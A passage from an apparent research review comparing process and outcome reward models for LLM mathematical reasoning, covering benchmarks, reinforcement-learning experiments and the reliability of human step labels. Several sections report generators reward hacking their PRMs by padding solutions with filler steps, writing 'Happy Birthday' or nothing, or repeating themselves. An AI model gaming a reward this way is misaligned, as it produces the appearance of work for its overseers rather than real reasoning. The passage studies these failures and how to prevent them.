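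The repairs by Xie and colleagues also change the kind of supervision. A model that checks whether a continuation corrects an earlier step is evaluating reasoning, which provides information that an answer key cannot. Ding and colleagues' method uses only final answers, so it remains outcome supervision.

### PRMs and ORMs compared again

OpenAI's PRM scored 5.8 points higher than its ORM when both ranked the same solutions. In later tests in mathematics, PRMs trained on human labels also beat ORMs. But a large PRM led a large ORM by less than a point, and in a comparison from September 2026, the PRM scored lower than the ORM. In each case, the training data explain part of the difference.

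Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) replicated the 2023 result in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained ORMs and PRMs under a common protocol, each in two forms. The discriminative form outputs a score directly, as OpenAI's reward models did, while the generative form first writes out a check. In mathematics, with PRM800K as training data, the discriminative PRM outperformed the discriminative ORM. But only about one in seven PRM800K solutions ends in a right answer, which is why Lightman and colleagues had trained their ORM on other data, and an ORM trained on PRM800K is a weaker baseline than OpenAI's was.

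The PRMs' lead disappeared outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each in 14 fields, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the steps. The discriminative ORM and PRM did equally well. The generative ORM was the most reliable of the four models and improved results in every field, while the generative PRM was not competitive.

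They give two reasons. The first is that mistakes in judging steps accumulate. With a 2% error rate per step, a PRM rejects 18% of sound ten-step solutions and 45% of sound 30-step solutions. A PRM that stops at the first error also gives no credit to a long solution in which the model corrects its mistake. The second reason is noise in the automatic labels. When the researchers added artificial noise to the step labels in mathematics, the discriminative PRM's performance fell sharply, while the generative ORM's hardly changed.

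The mathematics experiment used human step labels and the other used a model's, so the two experiments differ in both subject and label quality. PRMs might keep their lead in law or medicine if experts labelled the steps. The test format also favours ORMs, because a solver who guesses among ten options is right one time in ten, and best-of-N counts a correct guess as a success. Lee and colleagues do show that a developer who must rely on automatic labels outside mathematics should not expect a PRM to rank solutions better than an ORM.

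*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports the near-tie between large models. The Qwen team compared a 72-billion-parameter ORM it had released earlier with a PRM of the same size that it had trained on the filtered labels. When choosing among eight solutions, the PRM averaged 69.3% and the ORM 68.9%, though the ORM was ahead on four of the seven datasets. On ProcessBench, however, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9, a gap that the ranking results did not show.

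*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports the deficit. The study trained models from Qwen3-4B on process labels, outcome labels or both. It tested them on the 500 MATH problems with solutions from six generators, and averaged the results for choosing among 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 solutions. A single random solution was right 64.4% of the time. Choosing with an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels raised this to 69.1%, and choosing with a model trained only on outcomes raised it to 73.9%. On ProcessBench, the PRM did better, scoring 56.6 to the outcome-trained model's 37.6.

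Three features of the set-up favoured outcome labels when ranking solutions. The researchers trained the PRM on only a fifth of PRM800K. The outcome labels were cleaner than plain final-answer checks because they came from a dataset whose creators had already used the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter ORM to remove doubtful examples. Finally, the researchers ranked solutions by the score after the last step, a method that the Qwen researchers found works well with Monte Carlo labels but poorly with human ones.

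Much of the gap also comes from one generator, a version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length and revise its own work. On its solutions, the PRM chose correctly 46.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for random choice and 62.4% for the outcome-trained model. Without this generator, the PRM trails by about 2.5 points instead of 4.8. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them gets no examples of successful corrections.

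The researchers' own reward model addresses this weakness. It keeps a running probability *pₜ* that the solution contains no unresolved error after step *t*. For every step it estimates a break probability *αₜ*, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability *βₜ*, that the step mends a faulty one:

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

If the first step has a break probability of 0.8, *p* falls from 1 to 0.2. If the second has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.6, *p* rises to 0.66. Under OpenAI's product rule, it could not rise. Step labels can train *p* at any step people have labeled. An outcome label can train the final value of *p*, and the correction then passes back to the earlier steps.

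This design allowed the researchers to change the labels while keeping the form of the reward model fixed.

| Labels used in training | Best-of-N, average | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to outcome labels improved ranking almost not at all, but the two together were much better for finding errors than either alone. On ProcessBench, the outcome-only version came within about two points of the step-only version, whereas the ordinary outcome-trained model had trailed the ordinary PRM by 19. A reward model's form therefore heavily affects how much it learns about steps from outcomes, as Fan and colleagues also found.

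## Experiments that train the solver by reinforcement learning

A PRM that ranks solutions better than an ORM may not be a better reward for training the generator. DeepMind's 2022 experiment found no advantage for the PRM as a reward, but it also varied the method of selecting solutions. Later researchers tested this with other reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

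Most later experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In each round, the generator writes several solutions to the same problem (64 in the paper's main training run), and each solution receives a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for every token, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The older algorithm PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, usually about as large as the generator. GRPO instead compares it with the average reward for that problem's solutions, so it doesn't need memory for a second network.

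With an outcome reward, solution *i* has a single reward *rᵢ*, and all its tokens share one advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

With step rewards, a PRM gives step *j* of solution *i* the reward *rᵢⱼ*. The algorithm normalises this against all the step rewards in the group, written **R**. The advantage of step *k* is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step to the last step *nᵢ*:

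$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{R})}, \qquad A_{i,k} = \sum_{j=k}^{n_i} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

Suppose the generator writes four two-step solutions to the problem about Tyrion's face masks. A strict PRM scores good steps 0.9 and bad steps 0.1. An answer check gives the solutions rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The eight step rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so good steps normalise to +1 and bad steps to −1.

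| Solution | Step rewards | Advantages, outcome reward | Advantages, step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 a day; 6 × 2 = 12 | 0.9, 0.9 | +1, +1 | +2, +1 |
| 3 × 2 = 6 a day; "2 days in a day", 6 × 2 = 12 | 0.9, 0.1 | +1, +1 | 0, −1 |
| 3 × 2 = 6 a day; the answer is 6 | 0.9, 0.1 | −1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| 3 + 2 = 5 a day; 5 × 2 = 10 | 0.1, 0.1 | −1, −1 | −2, −1 |

The outcome reward makes the nonsense about "2 days in a day" more likely, while the step rewards make it less likely. In the solution that stops at 6, the outcome reward also penalises the correct first line, but the step rewards do not.

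However, the sum lets a generator earn more reward by adding lines that contribute nothing to the solution. If the sound solution gained a third line that only repeated the answer, and the PRM also gave that line 0.9, the advantage of the first step would rise from 2 to about 2.7.

Shao and colleagues compared step rewards with outcome rewards on a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, and step rewards did better on two benchmarks. They show this only as learning curves and state no margin. The step rewards came from a PRM trained like Math-Shepherd, on Monte Carlo step labels, and such a PRM would probably give the "2 days in a day" line a high reward. The outcome rewards also came from a reward model, not directly from an answer check. The result suggests that spreading outcome information over the steps can help a small generator, but it doesn't show the value of judging whether steps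 are correct.

They also expected a reward model to become less reliable as the generator changed. In a further experiment with a 7-billion-parameter generator, they retrained the reward model on the generator's new solutions, mixed with 10% of older data. Two rounds of retraining improved the results significantly, with most of the improvement in the first round.

### A half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems

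The largest reported advantage for step rewards comes from a much smaller model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 500 million parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. They used no reward model. For the process reward, a program compared the calculations in a solution with those in the human-written reference solution and computed the share that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three mixtures combined the two:

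$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

| Training reward | Right final answers on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 33.13% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| Process only | 63.73% |

The untrained model answered directly, without writing steps, so the gains over the first row include the benefit of writing out the working. The ten-point gap between process-only and outcome-only training is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems, which gives it a standard error of about two points. But Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, with one random seed, and they call the gap indicative rather than statistically confirmed. The 10% mixture scored below both pure rewards. They attribute this to conflicting signals, but chance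 differences of several points between training runs would also explain it, which is a reason for caution about the ten-point gap.

The process-only generator also received more information. The outcome reward used one number per problem from the dataset, while the process reward used every intermediate result in a human solution. The last of those results is usually the final answer, so "process-only" training rewarded right answers too. The experiment is therefore closer to DeepMind's comparison of imitation with outcome-only training than to a test of a PRM. Fine-tuning the same model on the reference solutions would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra information.

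The process reward is also a single number for the whole solution. Under GRPO, every token in the solution therefore gets the same advantage, so the reward doesn't show which step was wrong. The process reward may have helped by giving partial credit. If a generator solves a problem one time in ten, all five of its attempts fail 59% of the time. The outcome rewards are then all 0, every advantage is 0, and the generator learns nothing from the problem. Under the process reward, a solution with two of four calculations right would still get a higher reward than one with none right.

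Palandye and colleagues say in their abstract that process-only training leads to "higher step validity and lower deviation from ground-truth chain length", but their audit of 45 test questions (15 each of easy, medium and hard) contradicts this.

| Training reward | Valid traces | Deviation from reference length, in steps | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
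| Outcome only | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| Process only | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

A trace counts as valid if its reasoning is well formed and free of contradictions and unsupported jumps. Process-only training produced about 10 valid traces out of 45, and outcome-only training produced about 18. The audit includes solutions with wrong answers as well as right ones, so it does not measure trace error. Because there were only 45 questions and one training run per reward, the difference of about eight traces is only suggestive, but it is in the opposite direction from the one the abstract reports.

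The researchers describe the process-only solutions as overly long, with duplicated steps and detours. GPT-4o, which sorted the errors, often found contradictions in these solutions. Outcome-only solutions were shorter but more often contained derivation or calculation errors. In one problem that required the perimeter of a rectangle, the process-only generator found the correct answer, 70 feet, while the outcome-only generator calculated the area, 300 square feet.

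The last column is hard to explain. Apart from its length penalty, the process reward measures the share of matching steps, yet the model trained on it matched fewer steps than the untrained one. Either the 45 questions are unrepresentative, or the audit's method of counting steps differed from the reward's.

### A process signal computed from the final answer

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, add what they call verifiable process supervision to GRPO. They divide a solution into segments at points where the generator was uncertain about the next token. After each segment, they append the correct final answer *y\** and read off the probability that the generator gives it. The signal for segment *k* is the change in this probability, where *x* is the problem and *z* the text so far:

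$$\Delta C_k = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_{\le k}) - \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_{\le k-1})$$

They multiply the change by 1.2 and add it to the outcome advantage, which is the same for all segments.

In GRPO-VPS, nobody labels the steps, and the only outside information is the answer key. In the face-mask solution, the generator might give 12 a probability of 0.5 after the first line and 0.95 after the false line about "2 days in a day", so the false line would earn +0.45. Under the definitions used for the other experiments, GRPO-VPS is outcome supervision. It distributes credit more finely, as Monte Carlo step labels do, but it doesn't require writing continuations.

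Wang and colleagues argue that their signal still reflects the quality of the steps. They compared it with the human labels in PRM800K on 600 solutions to 100 problems and obtained F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80. These scores give their claim limited support, because about 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, and a rule that called every step in such a set correct would have an F1 of 0.84 for correct steps. If their sample has a similar make-up and their F1 refers to correct steps, the signal did no better than that rule.

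They tested the method on two Qwen2.5-Math models after training on MATH. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks (MATH, OlympiadBench and the competitions AMC 2023 and AIME 2024), with four sampled solutions per problem.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 21.3% |
| GRPO with final-answer check | 41.0% | 51.2% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant, with final-answer check | 41.4% | 51.0% |
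| GRPO with a publicly released PRM | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6% | 52.3% |

GRPO-VPS scored 2.6 points higher than plain GRPO at the smaller size and 1.1 points higher at the larger, and its solutions were 11% and 14% shorter, respectively. Much of the 2.6-point lead came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. On MATH, the lead was 3.4 points at the smaller size and 0.2 at the larger.

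The gain on MATH at the smaller size is probably real. The researchers tried eight weights for the signal, and accuracy rose steadily from 68.8% without it to 72.2% at a weight of 1.2, then fell to 69.7% at 1.6. Random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce such a smooth curve. However, the researchers seem to have chosen the weight using these same results, which may slightly inflate the reported lead.

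The signal could not replace the outcome reward. Used alone, it reached 50.1% on MATH, against 68.8% for the outcome reward alone.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

The company behind DeepSeekMath trained its best-known reasoning model without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes large-scale reinforcement learning with rewards computed by fixed rules. The developers warn of reward hacking, in which the solver may find shortcuts that score well, and say that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit this way as training progresses.

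*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, summarises the reasons DeepSeek's researchers gave for dropping PRMs early in the project. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires retraining the reward model.

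Because this is a developer's report of a failed attempt and not a controlled comparison, it doesn't establish how much worse the PRM runs were, or whether using the same PRM differently would have worked. Defining a step is also easier in mathematics, where solutions divide fairly naturally into lines. However, other researchers have tested the claim about reward hacking.

### Repeated steps, empty steps and "Happy Birthday"

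Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. They rewarded correct final answers in every run and added scores from either an ORM or a PRM. The PRM was trained on Monte Carlo step labels, with eight continuations per step.

| Reward | Right answers on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Final-answer check | 30.6% |
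| Final-answer check and ORM | 30.6% |
| Final-answer check and PRM, summed | 11.2% |

The ORM made no difference, presumably because it only predicts what the answer check already determines. The PRM made the generator much worse than it was before training. The figure in the table is from the end of the first pass through the data, and the generator got worse after that.

The generator could increase its return by adding steps with little mathematical content. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97. It then wrote single words and an emoji, which scored lower but still added to the total. This solution earned a return of 146, while a correct answer was worth 5.

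Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing solutions. The total reward rose when they added lines like "Step done." or repeated a middle step. Penalising each step by a fixed amount did not reliably stop this.

They then tried two changes to the reward, without retraining the PRM. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose points. "Delta" gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. With step scores *r* and *K* steps, the last of which receives no process reward, the sum from step *k* onwards reduces to a single score:

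$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Ten filler lines scored at 0.9 would add 9 points to the plain sum but nothing to this one. With both changes, the same PRM and generator reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% using the answer check alone.

The gain was also small on other models. On three generators with 7 billion parameters, adding the corrected PRM reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.4 points when the generators always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled tokens at random, as they do during training, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

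Reinforcement learning can collapse even when the PRM was trained on human labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, about as well as the Qwen researchers' PRM trained on the same labels. When they trained the solver on summed rewards from this PRM, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the solver's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

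Here the PRM gave high rewards to opening remarks about how to approach the problem and negative rewards to wrong calculations, so the generator learned to write the remarks and leave out the calculations.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum, which many researchers also use to rank finished solutions with a PRM. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's reward, and later steps receive 0. A made-up solution with one wrong step shows the difference.

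| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM's reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sum from this step onwards | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Minimum rule | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Summing the rewards gives even the wrong step a positive value before the comparison with the rest of the group, because the reward for the good step after it is larger than the penalty for the wrong one. The minimum rule penalises the wrong step and the steps that led to it, and adding good steps cannot raise the score.

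With the minimum rule, Cheng and colleagues could train on the PRM alone. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Generator | No further training | Answer check | PRM | PRM, with answer checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

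The PRM alone did about as well as the answer check. It also reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps, so step rewards may speed up learning even where they don't improve the end result. The comparison is not exact, because the PRM-only runs used half the learning rate.

The five-point lead of the combined reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from one small benchmark, AMC 2023. The model trained with the combined reward solved 33 of its 40 problems, while the models trained with the answer check alone and the PRM alone each solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the average score was 46.0% with the combined reward and 45.3% with the answer check alone.

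The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At about step 270, the PRM-only generator began to write replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether more will follow, so it did not mark these replies as wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only experiment. They report the best saved version of each model, so their results do not show the later collapse. A developer without an answer key might not know when to stop training.

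Answer checks on 10% of the problems prevented this failure, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, another run collapsed at step 365. The generator had started to produce long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them. The PRM did not penalize the repetition because its training data contained no examples of it. Within five updates, the generator had learned to repeat itself and its accuracy had dropped sharply.

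The form of the exploit depends on details of the reward. In another version of Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, longer solutions lost more points when compared with the group, and the generator put its whole solution into one very long step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that when the researchers changed the pattern of labels used to train a supervised PRM, the generator stopped producing trivial replies but exploited the new PRM in the same way, by writing the full solution as a single long step. The generator took longer to exploit their unsupervised PRM, but after about the hundredth round of training it wrote one sensible sentence about how to solve an equation and stopped.

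The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists excessive padding and extremely short solutions as known ways of exploiting reward models in mathematics.

A PRM may also give a well-written wrong solution a higher total than a clumsy right one. To prevent this, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres the PRM's scores separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. The scores then affect how the generator learns from solutions with the same outcome, without giving wrong solutions as a group an undeserved bonus. The researchers found consistent gains on several mathematics benchmarks. Further tests indicated that the gains came from the centring and from giving unstable scores less weight, not merely from adding process rewards.

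### Model size, reward quality and summation

The advantage varies in size, which could be due to the size of the generator, the quality of the step rewards, or the way the algorithm combines them. The table compares training with step rewards against training with only a final-answer check. The PRM results from Gao and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues use their corrected rules.

| Study | Generator | Source of step rewards | Answer check alone | With step rewards | Difference |
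|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reference solutions | 53.8% | 63.7% | +10.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 30.6% | 31.4% | +0.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 60.1% | 60.5% | +0.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PRM, human labels | 40.6% | 40.3% | −0.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM, human labels | 48.3% | 49.3% | +1.0 |
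| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Released PRM | 41.0% | 40.7% | −0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Released PRM | 51.2% | 52.0% | +0.8 |

The smallest generator gained by far the most, but it also had a different kind of reward, easier problems and access to human solutions. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, there is no sign that smaller models benefit more. In two of the three studies, the PRM did slightly better with the larger generator, but differences of about a point are too small to establish a trend. Partial credit should help whenever a generator rarely solves its training problems, whether it is a large model on hard problems or a small one on GSM8K.

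The quality of the step rewards probably matters, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much. The largest gain came in a single run that used rewards taken from reference solutions. Cheng and colleagues used a PRM trained on human labels, and training still collapsed. After the correction, that PRM's advantage was about as small as that of PRMs trained on other labels. A direct test would train the same generator with several PRMs that differ only in their labels.

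The strongest evidence is on how to combine rewards, because two teams changed the combination rule while keeping the PRM and the generator fixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 11.2% with a plain sum to 31.4% with the corrected sum. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the average rose from about 30% to 49.3%. These gains of about 20 points are many times larger than any difference in the table between a PRM and an answer check. Combining step rewards badly can ruin training, but even when combined well they have added at most about a point in the comparisons with an ordinary PRM on the Math models, and 1.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

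None of these controlled comparisons used a generator with more than 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's researchers worked at a much larger scale, but they gave reasons for abandoning PRMs, not a measured difference, so it is unclear whether a minimum rule or a similar correction would have made PRMs work for them.

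## How reliable human step labels are, and what they cost

A PRM trained on human labels learns the labellers' mistakes along with their judgement. When people read solutions to measure trace error, their mistakes directly affect the reported result. DeepMind and OpenAI both screened their labellers but showed them different material and asked them different questions.

### Two labelling procedures

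| | DeepMind, grade-school problems | OpenAI, competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Shown with the solution | A full reference solution | The right final answer only |
| Task | Mark the first major mistake, if any | Mark steps positive, neutral or negative, up to the first negative |
| Entry test | 3 of 4 solutions right | 75% agreement with the researchers on 30 problems |
| Collected | Labels for 675 problems | 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions |
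| Used in training | 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems | About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions |

The labels in the two datasets took different amounts of work to produce. DeepMind's annotators made one decision per solution, which the researchers converted into a label for every step, so the 9,856 labels came from about 1,560 decisions. OpenAI's labellers judged each step separately.

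Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one approach. They supplied the final answer because it can help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. The experience of Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind suggests that the worry about bias was reasonable. They at first asked annotators to rewrite the mistaken step as well as mark it, but some of the rewritten steps stuck too closely to the reference solution when the model was following a different but valid approach. They dropped the rewriting task.

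The two groups also defined errors differently. DeepMind's annotators looked for a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo. Under OpenAI's instructions, a step is positive if it is correct, reasonable in context, contains only computations that are easy to verify, and makes progress. A step that meets every condition except progress is neutral, and any other step is negative. In the face-mask problem, the line "there are seven days in a week" would be correct for DeepMind and neutral for OpenAI. A line that gives the right result of a long calculation without showing the work would be correct for DeepMind but negative under a literal reading of OpenAI's instructions. The negative labels in PRM800K therefore cover some steps that are hard to follow as well as steps that are false.

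OpenAI changed its labelling procedure after a first phase that supplied about 5% of the data. In that phase, labellers rated several alternatives for each next step, and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen good step. Labellers spent much of their time on long runs of neutral steps that made no progress. In the second phase, they read complete solutions generated in advance and stopped at the first negative step.

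DeepMind's entry test for annotators had four questions, each using a solution for which three of the researchers had independently agreed on the first major mistake. Of 91 candidates, 21 were accepted. A candidate who finds the right step only half the time would still pass such a short test 31% of the time, which may be why four of the 21 annotators later did badly. Two annotators labelled each solution for a fifth of the training problems, and the researchers removed these four because their agreement with the others fell below 75%. Removing them discarded 21% of the labelled data. When the researchers read the disputed solutions, they found that these annotators had typically made errors.

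OpenAI's test for labellers was longer, but it was more lenient in accepting any step that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. The researchers also added 10 to 20 more test problems to each round of labelling, dismissed labellers whose work fell too far in quality, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. About a quarter of the labels were not used to train the PRM, because they came from quality checks or covered steps that a labeller could not judge.

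The number of errors remaining in PRM800K is hard to estimate. Lightman and colleagues' account of the data collection gives no rate of agreement between labellers on ordinary problems, and the entry test tolerated disagreement on up to a quarter of the questions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that a PRM trained on PRM800K found errors better than PRMs trained on larger automatically labelled sets. This is the best indirect evidence that the human labels are good, but it doesn't give an error rate. The uncertainty affects other research too, because Xie and colleagues treated PRM800K as the truth when they found that Monte Carlo labels matched it on only 61% to 67% of steps. Any human error in PRM800K counts against the Monte Carlo labels in that figure.

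Labellers' expectations may cause some errors. Most of the solutions in PRM800K end in a wrong answer, and the labellers knew the right one, so they usually knew that a solution contained a mistake. This helps a labeller find a real mistake, but it may also lead them to mark a valid step as wrong because it looks odd. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar situation, in which clinicians evaluated a language model's answers to 319 medical exam questions. Before the last 170, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did rather poorly on the set. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and agreed with the answer key more often than before. The other clinicians, who shared the questions among them, did not change. The warning therefore affected at most one clinician's judgements, which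 improved.

### Agreement beyond chance

After the removals, two DeepMind annotators chose the same first mistake in 92% of the training solutions that both had read. On the solutions used to measure trace error, all of which reached the right final answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was correct. Uesato and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. It was 0.915 for the training labels and 0.34 for the trace-error labels.

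Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Let *pₒ* be the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement we would expect if each annotator kept their usual rate of objecting but chose the solutions at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. We can turn the formula round to find the chance agreement behind DeepMind's trace-error labels:

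$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.87 - 0.34}{1 - 0.34} \approx 0.80$$

Chance agreement is this high because the annotators accept the large majority of solutions. If both object to the same share *q* of solutions, they agree by chance with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.80 when *q* is about 11%. The table shows what this implies for 1,000 solutions.

| | Expected by chance | Implied by DeepMind's figures |
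|---|---|---|
| Both accept the solution | 791 | 824 |
| Only one objects | 197 | 130 |
| Both object | 12 | 46 |

Each annotator objects to 111 of the 1,000 solutions, and the other shares the objection in 46 of those cases, or about 41%. The overall agreement rate of 87% obscures how often the annotators disagree when one of them objects.

Two annotators seldom agree by chance on the training labels, because each is looking for the first mistake and has many steps to choose from. The reported figures imply chance agreement of around 6%. That is a little low for solutions that average six steps, but kappa would still be 0.91 if chance agreement were 15%. The researchers point out that their estimate of agreement is also slightly too high because they used the same doubly labelled solutions to decide which annotators to remove. They expect the effect to be small, because most annotators were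 either clearly reliable or clearly unreliable.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kappas to the kinds of mistakes in the solutions. A solution with a wrong answer often contains a clear-cut mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. The final answer probably contributes too, because annotators get a hint from a wrong answer that they don't get from a right one. An annotator who sees 446 where the reference solution to the bird problem has 374 knows that something went wrong and only has to find it.

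Kappa can be higher even when raw agreement is lower. In another part of FindTheFlaws, two medically qualified reviewers checked 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgery. They agreed on 80% of the sentences, a lower rate than DeepMind's annotators reached on whole solutions. But the reviewers objected to about a third of the sentences on average, so they would have agreed on only about 54% by chance, and the published counts give a kappa of at least 0.56.

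### How disagreement affects trace error

Trace error is measured only on solutions that reach the right answer, where the annotators agreed least. The table compares DeepMind's published averages with two other rates, one counting a solution as faulty only if both annotators object to it and the other if either does.

| Training of the generator | Choice of answer | Both object | Average | At least one objects |
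|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Majority vote | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Outcome-only | ORM | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| Prompt, then selection by ORM | ORM | 2.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 0.6% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Imitation | PRM | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Imitation, then selection by ORM | ORM | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

DeepMind's main finding still holds. The outcome-only generator's trace error is 1.6 or 1.8 times the imitation generator's, depending on the rule. Sampling 200 solutions adds some error, but the 8.4-point gap is still nearly three times its standard error of about 2.9 points.

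The fall from 12.4% to 5.5%, which the researchers credit to selecting training solutions by ORM, is much less certain. If a solution counts only when both annotators object to it, the rate rises from 2.1% to 2.6%, or from about four solutions in 200 to about five. The whole improvement is in solutions that only one annotator objected to. Those objections may well be right, since one careful reader can catch a subtle error that another misses, but they may also be complaints about style, like the one about a blank line. A third reader for the disputed solutions would have helped settle this.

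The study's lowest trace error, 3.4%, comes entirely from solutions that only one of the two annotators faulted, about 14 of the 200. If each annotator had rejected 3.4% of the solutions at random, we would expect both to reject the same solution in 0.2 cases out of 200, so these labels give no evidence that the annotators were responding to the same flaws. A system that made no wrong steps would get a similar score if each annotator mistakenly rejected 3% of sound solutions. The best systems may still make reasoning errors, but the differences between 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.8% are not evidence of which kind of supervision is better.

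### How later benchmarks handled disagreement

Researchers who built tests of error finding needed labels they could treat as correct, and needed them for harder problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics for *ProcessBench* and made them pass an exam and a tutorial. The annotators still hesitated over olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. OpenAI's labellers had worked on competition problems without reference solutions, although MATH is easier than most of ProcessBench.

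Three experts read each solution and marked the first error. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three had given the same answer. The researchers threw out the solutions on which no three of five agreed, which removed about 30% of the total. The table shows how often the first three experts all agreed on the 3,400 remaining solutions.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
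|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged faulty | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Solutions judged correct | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

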